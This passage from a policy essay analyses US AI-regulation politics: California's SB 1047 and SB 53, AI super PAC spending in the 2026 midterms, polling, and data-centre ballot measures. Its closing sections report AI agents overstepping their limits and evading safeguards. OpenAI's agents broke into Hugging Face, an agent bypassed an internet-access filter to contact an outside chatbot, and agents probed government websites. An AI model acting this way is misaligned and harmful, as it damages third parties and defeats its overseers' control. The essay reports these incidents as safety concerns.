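Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, after Wiener had removed a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, although small specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lindblom would have expected this remark, but it doesn't prove that the economic argument decided the matter, because a governor who sincerely thought the bill badly designed could have written the same message.

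Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
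| Safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

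For a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, the highest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 is the second-best version of SB 1047. It requires companies to explain publicly how they address catastrophic risks, but mostly lets them choose their own precautions.

### Whether moderation reduces resistance

Some campaigners drew a different lesson from the veto of SB 1047. They argued that if the companies would fight even a bill that mild, supporters of AI safety gain nothing by being moderate and might as well ask for a pause.

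Newsom's veto of SB 1047 can't by itself show that resistance rises with a bill's cost, because California's legislature had no pause bill to compare it with. SB 1047 passed the legislature and needed only his signature, so it got much further than any proposal to pause frontier AI has in the United States. A better comparison is with SB 53, which had the same author and faced the same governor. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Industry associations still opposed it, but the campaign against it was much quieter, and Newsom signed it. This suggests that resistance does rise with cost, although the comparison is imperfect because a year had passed, AI had become more capable, and Newsom could point to a report he had commissioned.

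New York gives the campaigners a stronger case. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law was modest, but an industry group later spent more than $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Companies have reasons to fight even a rule that costs little to follow, because it sets a precedent, creates officials who may ask for more, and adds to the number of state laws they must follow.

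Moderating the bills did not end the industry's opposition. In both states, though, the industry's opponents got a law, because a governor who would not accept the stronger bill accepted the weaker one. Sponsors needed to win over the governor, who could veto the bill, so a compromise is better judged by whether the governor will accept it than by whether OpenAI or Meta stops complaining. None of this shows that a demand for a pause would have fared as well.

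### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the group that targeted Bores, is a network of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). It wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which was to collect a very large sum, punish candidates who favour regulation, and reward friends in both parties. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and receives much of its money from Anthropic.

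After the elections, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future therefore appears to have got better results for less money.

A win rate, however, depends mainly on whom a group chooses to support. The effect of the money is

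wins with the money − wins the same candidates would have had without it

and nobody can observe the last part. If Leading the Future's candidates already had an average chance of 85%, they would have been expected to win 41 races with no help at all. Many of them were in that position. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) described the network backing frontrunners whom Trump had endorsed, such as Julia Letlow in Louisiana. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

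The super PACs' record looks worse when measured by dollars instead of candidates. White's *Election results* tracked super PAC money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. In the primaries, the groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side, because the groups won many cheap contests and lost some expensive ones.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, according to a news report on the website of the advocacy group Encode. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not be taking his cues from them. The industry therefore got another supporter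 of regulation in place of Bores. The result also counts against the view that money decides elections, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

The race hurt Leading the Future. It stirred up AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. But the money may have influenced people who weren't running in Manhattan. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, thought the aim was to intimidate legislators into "not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This would be the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, which a win rate doesn't measure. The best evidence would be a fall in the number of AI bills from legislators who face competitive primaries, but nobody in this debate has checked for one.

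In South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Senate campaign of the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The AI money was not enough to elect Graham, but the result can't show whether it narrowed or widened her loss. Republicans lost all over the country, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* blamed the cost of living and the war in Iran as well as the usual midterm swing against the president's party. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and he also won.

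Winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of the group's money, has called for federal guardrails. Even so, a donor can benefit from a little goodwill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that only wants to stop a bill needs far fewer allies there than its opponents do.

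### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for this spending vary widely because they cover different things. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC's analysis of filings up to 20 October, puts spending on federal candidates close to Stan's figure. The networks' overall totals are much higher.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
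| $117 million | All spending by the two networks ($54 million + $63 million), partly on Public First's own figures | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $78.5 million | AI groups' spending on federal candidates, to 20 October | UA.News |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in congressional primaries | Sledge |

The difference between $117 million and $79 million is probably spending on state races, such as Donalds's, and on other activity that isn't for or against a federal candidate. CNBC's figures don't quite add up, because the spending it lists for each side in primaries and general elections comes to $73 million.

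The totals for Bores also depend on which groups are counted. Fortune's $27 million includes every pro-safety group that supported him, and those groups together spent $19 million. The two main networks alone spent about $23 million, or $21.3 million in Sledge's analysis. For Graham, NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million, while most other reports gave $4.8 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributed all $4.8 million to a new super PAC called Building the Future. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* divided it between that group and Leading the Future's Republican arm. The divided account is more plausible, since the Daily Caller reported that the Republican arm spent over $2 million of its own.

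The money a group announces also differs from the money it spends. Leading the Future claimed $140 million in commitments. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that the group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Part of the difference may have gone through the network's other committees and its nonprofit arm, which Citation Needed says need not disclose its donors. The group had a reason to quote the biggest number available, because a large announcement requires little spending and may frighten a legislator as much as an actual campaign would.

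### What a divided industry does to Olson's prediction

Olson's theory predicts that the AI companies will outspend the public's defenders. In 2026 they did not, because one of them, Anthropic, helped fund the other side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First's organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, though its money could still pay for other work, freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

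This can be reconciled with Olson, who assumes that the members of the small group want the same thing. If one of the five companies in the earlier example expected to gain $50 million from the audit rule, a $10 million campaign that raised the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would be worth only $5 million to it. The company wouldn't pay for the campaign alone, but it would contribute if others did. If it expected to gain more than $100 million, it would pay for the whole campaign. The households would then have a campaign that they could not have organised themselves. In Wilson's terms, the fight over AI rules has moved from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics, with well-funded organisations on both sides.

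A company might have a selfish reason to support a rule, such as already having the safety staff the rule would require. Its leaders might also believe that an accident at a rival would harm everybody. The company would make the same donations for either reason.

The division within the AI industry helps some proposals much more than others. NDTV Profit described both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. They disagree about audits, transparency and whether federal law should override state law, but neither is spending money to promote a halt. Yet 52% of registered voters told CNBC that companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules. The division has put regulation on the agenda, but it may also be helping to keep a pause off it. Anthropic's money therefore helps supporters of the FRONTIER Act, but it doesn't obviously help Irreplaceable, the group campaigning for a freeze.

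### Landau-Taylor's critique of the safety movement

Campaigners for AI safety also have money, allies and ambitions, so the same questions apply to them. In the *Palladium Magazine* essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that the movement had become skilled at gaining power and had used it to bring about what it feared.

Landau-Taylor's main evidence is the origin of the AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by an institute set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A conference on AI safety helped inspire OpenAI. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's largest funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI. People who later left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic. Landau-Taylor argued that the movement persuaded entrepreneurs to build superintelligence by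 convincing them that it was possible and would be enormously powerful.

He expected the same thing to happen with governments. If campaigners convinced the US government that AI would decide humanity's future, it would develop AI for the military, as he thinks it has done with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would carry on in government laboratories. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint that loud predictions of imminent human-level AI led the government to try to seize the technology.

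Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help. Buying time makes sense only if society will handle AI better later, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. He doesn't think the movement could direct events once it had power, because its members disagree about almost everything except slowing down. For example, some want to stay ahead of China, while others want a treaty with it. In his view, this disagreement lets opportunists take the movement's money and researchers for their own ends. He would prefer that people who fear AI work on improving institutions in general.

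The essay drew many replies on the forum LessWrong, where a post titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* linked to it. The most common reply was that he had mistaken the purpose of delay, because campaigners mostly want time for research on controlling AI, which accumulates even while governments decline. This answers his argument about institutions if the research can succeed, which several commenters doubted. One participant thought that research would not be enough without agreements and enforcement, in which case the quality of institutions still matters.

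Another commenter objected that most of the policy organisations Landau-Taylor criticised aren't seeking a pause, but want transparency, safety research and the groundwork for international agreements. Readers disagreed about the danger of a military programme. Some had held the same fear for years. One hoped that a government that took AI seriously would speed up safety research more than AI development, because safety spending was so small that it could grow many times over. That is possible, but a government that fears losing a race may not spend its money that way.

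A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded much of the history in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* but still defended slowing AI development. The commenter expected that if AI is dangerous, smaller disasters would come first, and that a slower pace would leave time to learn from them.

Landau-Taylor's history is the best part of his case. It shows that safety advocates helped the companies with money, introductions and recruits, but not how much later the same technology would have arrived without them. Google and Meta also had large AI research groups and commercial reasons to expand them. His prediction about government is too simple. The federal government can fund military AI and regulate commercial AI at the same time, as it has done with nuclear technology. SB 53 passed without halting research or moving it into a military laboratory. Still, his warning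 is useful for anyone who plans to persuade a president that AI is all-powerful, because the president may believe it and want that power.

### Where political analysis goes wrong

Analysts of power often explain a result after the fact with a theory that would have explained the opposite result equally well. When Bores lost, some people credited the industry's money, while a critic quoted by Axios argued that Leading the Future knew it was not responsible. Had he won, people could easily have said that the money provoked a backlash. Explanations also conflicted after the 2012 elections, in which conservative super PACs lost many races. *The Washington Post* found that outside money had "no discernible impact" on most contests, as CJR recorded, while a spokesman for two of the losing groups told the Center for Public Integrity that super PACs had kept the presidential race close. The results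 alone could not show who was right. A prediction made beforehand is more useful. In the summer of 2026, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the AI industry's spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office", and readers can check this in 2027 against the bills that committees approve.

Arguments about motive are even harder to test. A critic can say that Anthropic opposes a rule to protect its profits or supports one to burden its rivals, so nothing Anthropic does could count against the theory. A more useful version would name in advance an action that would count against it, such as supporting a rule that costs Anthropic more than OpenAI. Some of Landau-Taylor's critics made the same mistake. One said that he had an axe to grind because he wanted technological progress, which may be true but does not answer his argument about military research.

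The worst mistake in studying interests and power is to forget to ask whether a policy would work. A ballot measure against a data centre can pass easily and move the building to the next county, without changing how carefully anyone trains the model inside it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 may have been convenient for him, but whether small models can be as dangerous as large ones is an engineering question that doesn't depend on his motives. Someone who counted only votes and donations would readily prefer SB 53 to SB 1047. But whether published safety plans prevent a disaster depends on whether the tests in them can find a dangerous ability and whether the company's engineers can fix what the tests find.

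## Whether public concern and crises turn into law

Campaigners for a pause have less money than the AI industry, but most Americans tell pollsters they want AI slowed down. Campaigners conclude that Congress could pass a pause. That follows only if people have settled views about AI, prefer a pause to other policies, and care enough to vote on the issue. Legislators would also have to do what the majority wants.

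### What people tell pollsters

Public opinion has favored slowing AI since the open letter of March 2023. In a YouGov poll that August, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts support for the letter's six-month pause at about 60%. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

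A majority that has lasted three years is probably more than a passing mood. But people can want slower AI without wanting a pause, and support falls when a question mentions a halt. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* show the largest majorities for caution, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows the least support for stopping.

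| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast despite mistakes? | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% |
| CNBC, 2026, registered voters | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% yes |
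| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026, 2,051 adults | How fast should AI develop? | Most said slower; very few wanted a complete stop |

The Axios Harris question made the alternative to caution sound reckless, and almost anybody would rather get something right. Still, these pollsters interviewed different people at different times, so wording may not explain the whole gap. A proper test would give each version of a question to a random half of the same sample. In a classic test of wording that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of respondents said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Proposing a "ban" on some kinds of AI might lose supporters in the same way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring support for slowing AI separately from support for banning it, with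 several statements for each.

People also want things that conflict. Most of CBS's respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. Fox's respondents disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people often hold several conflicting considerations and answer survey questions based on whichever comes to mind. If he is right, a serious attempt at a pause would lose some supporters once opponents ran ads about China.

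Party loyalty could reduce support for a pause. In an NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 20% preferred the Republicans on the issue and 19% the Democrats, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). By October the Democrats led 26% to 19% in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, though 49% trusted neither party, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters more often adopt the policies of a politician they already like than choose a politician for his policies. If Democrats champion a pause and Trump attacks it, Republican support for it could fall even if voters learn nothing new about AI.

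### How much AI mattered in November

Salience is how much weight an issue has in people's political choices, as distinct from which side they take. A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to think about the voters who would switch because of an issue:

votes gained = (share in favour × share of them who would switch) − (share against × share of them who would switch)

In a hypothetical electorate, 60% of voters favour a pause and 40% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who supported the pause would gain 1.2% of the vote and lose 2%, despite siding with the majority.

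AI seems to have become very important to voters by the November 2026 elections. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters also expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported.

But voters could name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption, according to exit poll results published by CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters had a similar result, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). NBC's question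 also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about electricity bills could have called them crucial.

How Republicans voted is better evidence of the issue's salience than what voters said about it. Most of them opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the issue did move votes. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after adjusting for party and ideology. The causation could also run the other way, since people who had turned against Trump may have come to dislike data centres because he was promoting them.

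Politicians behaved as if the issue could hurt them. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned that data centres were a heavy liability for Jon Husted, their candidate in Ohio, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Husted and Abbott both lost their elections.

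### How many data-centre measures passed

Voters also decided on data centres directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after every result was in, gives the best count. On 3 November, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. Talking Points Memo described these results as 40 limits that voters approved, but at most 39 restrictions passed, because voters in at least one community limited data centres by rejecting a proposal to open public land to them.

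Other totals differ mainly in what they include. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) used a count by the election website Ballotpedia, which found 46 of 47 results in favour of limits across all of 2026. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 45 measures on the morning after the vote, when five places had yet to report. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* described a tracker with 33 measures to limit data centres, all passing, and 13 to permit them, of which 11 were failing. The 33 passing and 11 failing measures make 44 results against data centres, which may be why FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 new restrictions.

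A win for data centre opponents can count as either a restriction passing or a permission failing, depending on how officials phrase the ballot question. For example, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists a vote in Augusta, Michigan, on whether to uphold the rezoning of land for a data centre, so opponents there had to vote no. Some tallies may also include attempts to remove local officials who had supported data centres.

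No state banned data centres, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests that ten did. The article reports at least six local bans.

### What the data-centre votes say about frontier AI

Most voters in these contests were concerned about local effects. In Ohio, which had the most measures, people talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry.

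The measures' content reflects this. Several apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. A ten-year ban in Kansas applies to sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead. Tom's Hardware, without naming a source, says that more than 300 local bans have delayed three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to add 38 gigawatts by 2027. The delayed power is about 6% of that. According to the National Law Review, existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. Their owners could therefore have a financial reason to support the next local ban.

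The votes were about AI as well as electricity. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. A data centre is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so someone who fears that AI will take her job can vote against one.

People have several fears about AI, and a pause would address only some of them. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would grow. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share but the lowest figure for any of the dangers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and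 about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. An audit law and a retraining fund could satisfy many of these people without stopping any company from training a model.

Congress may satisfy public concern about AI with smaller measures. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would change how the federal government issues permits and protect households from paying for data centres through their electricity bills. It comfortably cleared the 60-vote threshold that every AI safety bill also faces, but it would not make frontier models any safer.

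### When legislators follow the majority

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). States were more likely to adopt a policy when it had more public support, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy. Changes that a narrow majority wanted were adopted about 30% of the time, and support from 80% of the public raised that only to about 43%. Gilens and Page also concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the wishes of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Critics dispute this, partly because the middle class and the rich wanted the same thing in about 90%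 of these cases. The 30% is still a useful starting point for estimating the chance of a pause, which 52% of voters support. The true chance is probably well below that, because a pause would cost powerful companies far more than most of those proposals and the president opposes it.

Legislators may nevertheless respond to opinions that voters hardly act on yet. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress worry about what an inattentive public would think if a challenger drew its attention to a vote. After the elections, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, similarly said in a syndicated article carried by NDTV Profit that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending. That fear could make members reluctant to vote openly against a popular AI bill, but it would put less pressure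 on a committee chair to bring the bill to a vote.

Even a popular bill that passes the legislature can fail to become law. Both chambers in Maine passed a pause on building data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. She did so despite conceding that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centres on the environment and electricity rates in other states.

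### Policy windows and focusing events

Public support matters more at some moments than at others, as John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems, specialists work out policies, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion, usually separately. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available policy and a favourable mood coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Somebody then has to persuade officials that a policy drafted earlier is the answer to the new problem. Windows tend to close quickly because officials think they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree, or turn to other news.

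A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. He found that their effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress to prevent future damage. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

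Crises have a mixed record of producing laws. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 15 years before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. About 90% of Americans then supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal that covered only some private sales got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed a gun law in 2022, a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all buyers.

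These cases suggest that the imaginary pause bill discussed earlier, with its 4.8% chance of adoption, was too optimistic about disasters. Its chances after a disaster were 70% in the Senate and 60% with the president. If both were half as large, the bill's chance after a disaster would be

0.95 × 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

and its overall chance would be

0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8%. More than half of that would still come from the cases in which a disaster happens, so campaigners have good reason to prepare for one.

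### After the Hugging Face attack

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had most of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it gave people a concrete example of AI doing something its developer had not intended. But it killed nobody, and its direct victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of.

Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report such incidents. Crowell & Moring date the bill to June and some other accounts date it to July, but on either date its sponsors had probably drafted it before the attack. Other bills addressed the attack more directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack someone, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted security standards for agents. Sanders and Casar followed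 with their superintelligence ban in September. All of these bills were still pending in mid-November.

A favorable political mood was missing. Republicans controlled both chambers, Trump opposed regulation, and members were about to go home and campaign. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut" by 16 September. That day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. A single senator can block such a request. Kennedy thought nothing more ambitious could pass before the elections, and probably not in the lame-duck session between the elections and January either. Two weeks later, Trump's voluntary accord with the companies gave anyone who preferred to wait a respectable reason to do so.

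A scandal at Nvidia that autumn created better conditions for restricting chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to the company's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Bills to restrict the sales already existed, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, which had to pass. In September, supporters of AI safety rules also had a problem to point to and draft bills, but they didn't have the party leaders' agreement or a must-pass bill.

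New members of Congress will change the political mood in January 2027, even without a new disaster. They include Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan, who has called for a pause on AI development, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus might become the kind of organised group that Birkland thought essential. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, and Trump will still be able to veto legislation.

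### Whether safety advocates should join a broad coalition

An organised group also needs supporters. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Far more people are angry about data centres, jobs or their children's use of chatbots. Safety advocates disagree about whether to join them.

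Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape what it does. He thinks the problems of data centres, job losses and extinction risk all stem from a few billionaires holding enormous power and answering to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks the movement has to take "side roads" through other issues to get there. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll, so the movement has little chance of getting it onto the agenda alone.

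The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. He worries that a coalition that takes up everyone's complaints will drop extinction risk as soon as it starts bargaining over a law. Demands that draw people to rallies, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy either. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Sherman's career shows that this danger is real. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. He later said he regretted the words.

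The November votes support McCoy's view of power and Leicht's view of policy. Local groups beat a wealthy industry almost everywhere they got a measure onto the ballot, which no campaign for a pause has come close to doing. But they mostly won limits on buildings. A resident who joins a coalition to lower her electricity bill has little reason to stay once Congress has lowered it, as the legislation that the Senate advanced on 9 November may do.

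Safety advocates would therefore do better to join coalitions for particular bills than a general campaign against AI. AI incident reporting is a promising subject for a bill because it is relevant to both loss of control and hacking, the danger that most people rated as a high risk. A pause is a poor one because many potential allies want AI to slow down but not stop. Advocates also need Republican votes in the Senate. In the ABC poll, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but 54% said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

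## Whether companies or a single country could pause

A company can pause its own AI work without a coalition or an act of Congress, and the United States could make its companies pause without waiting for China. Either is easier to arrange than a worldwide pause, but may achieve much less because everyone else can carry on.

Pauses differ in who stops, what they stop doing and what lets them start again.

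| Pause | Who stops | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months |
| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | The United States | Building and upgrading AI data centres | A later law |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, April 2026 | One company | General release | The company's decision |
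| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | One company | Some training of its latest models | The company's decision, after two weeks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | The United States | Training, changing and releasing the most advanced models | A new department with staff and safety rules |

Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals, but it does nothing about a model that gets out of control during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Halting data centre construction still lets companies train better models in the centres they already have. Only halting training directly stops models from becoming more capable, and companies have the most reason to resist it.

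Campaigners also disagree about whether to settle the terms for restarting development before a pause begins. *What Happens After We Stop AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody needs to settle them before trying to stop. That view is open to a protest group but not to a legislator, because a bill with no provision for ending the pause would be a ban.

### What companies stopped in 2026

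Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Dario Amodei promised the council that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. Both companies had stopped some of their work that summer.

After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

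OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent got round a filter on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools, including training and testing, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). AP linked the pause to other incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

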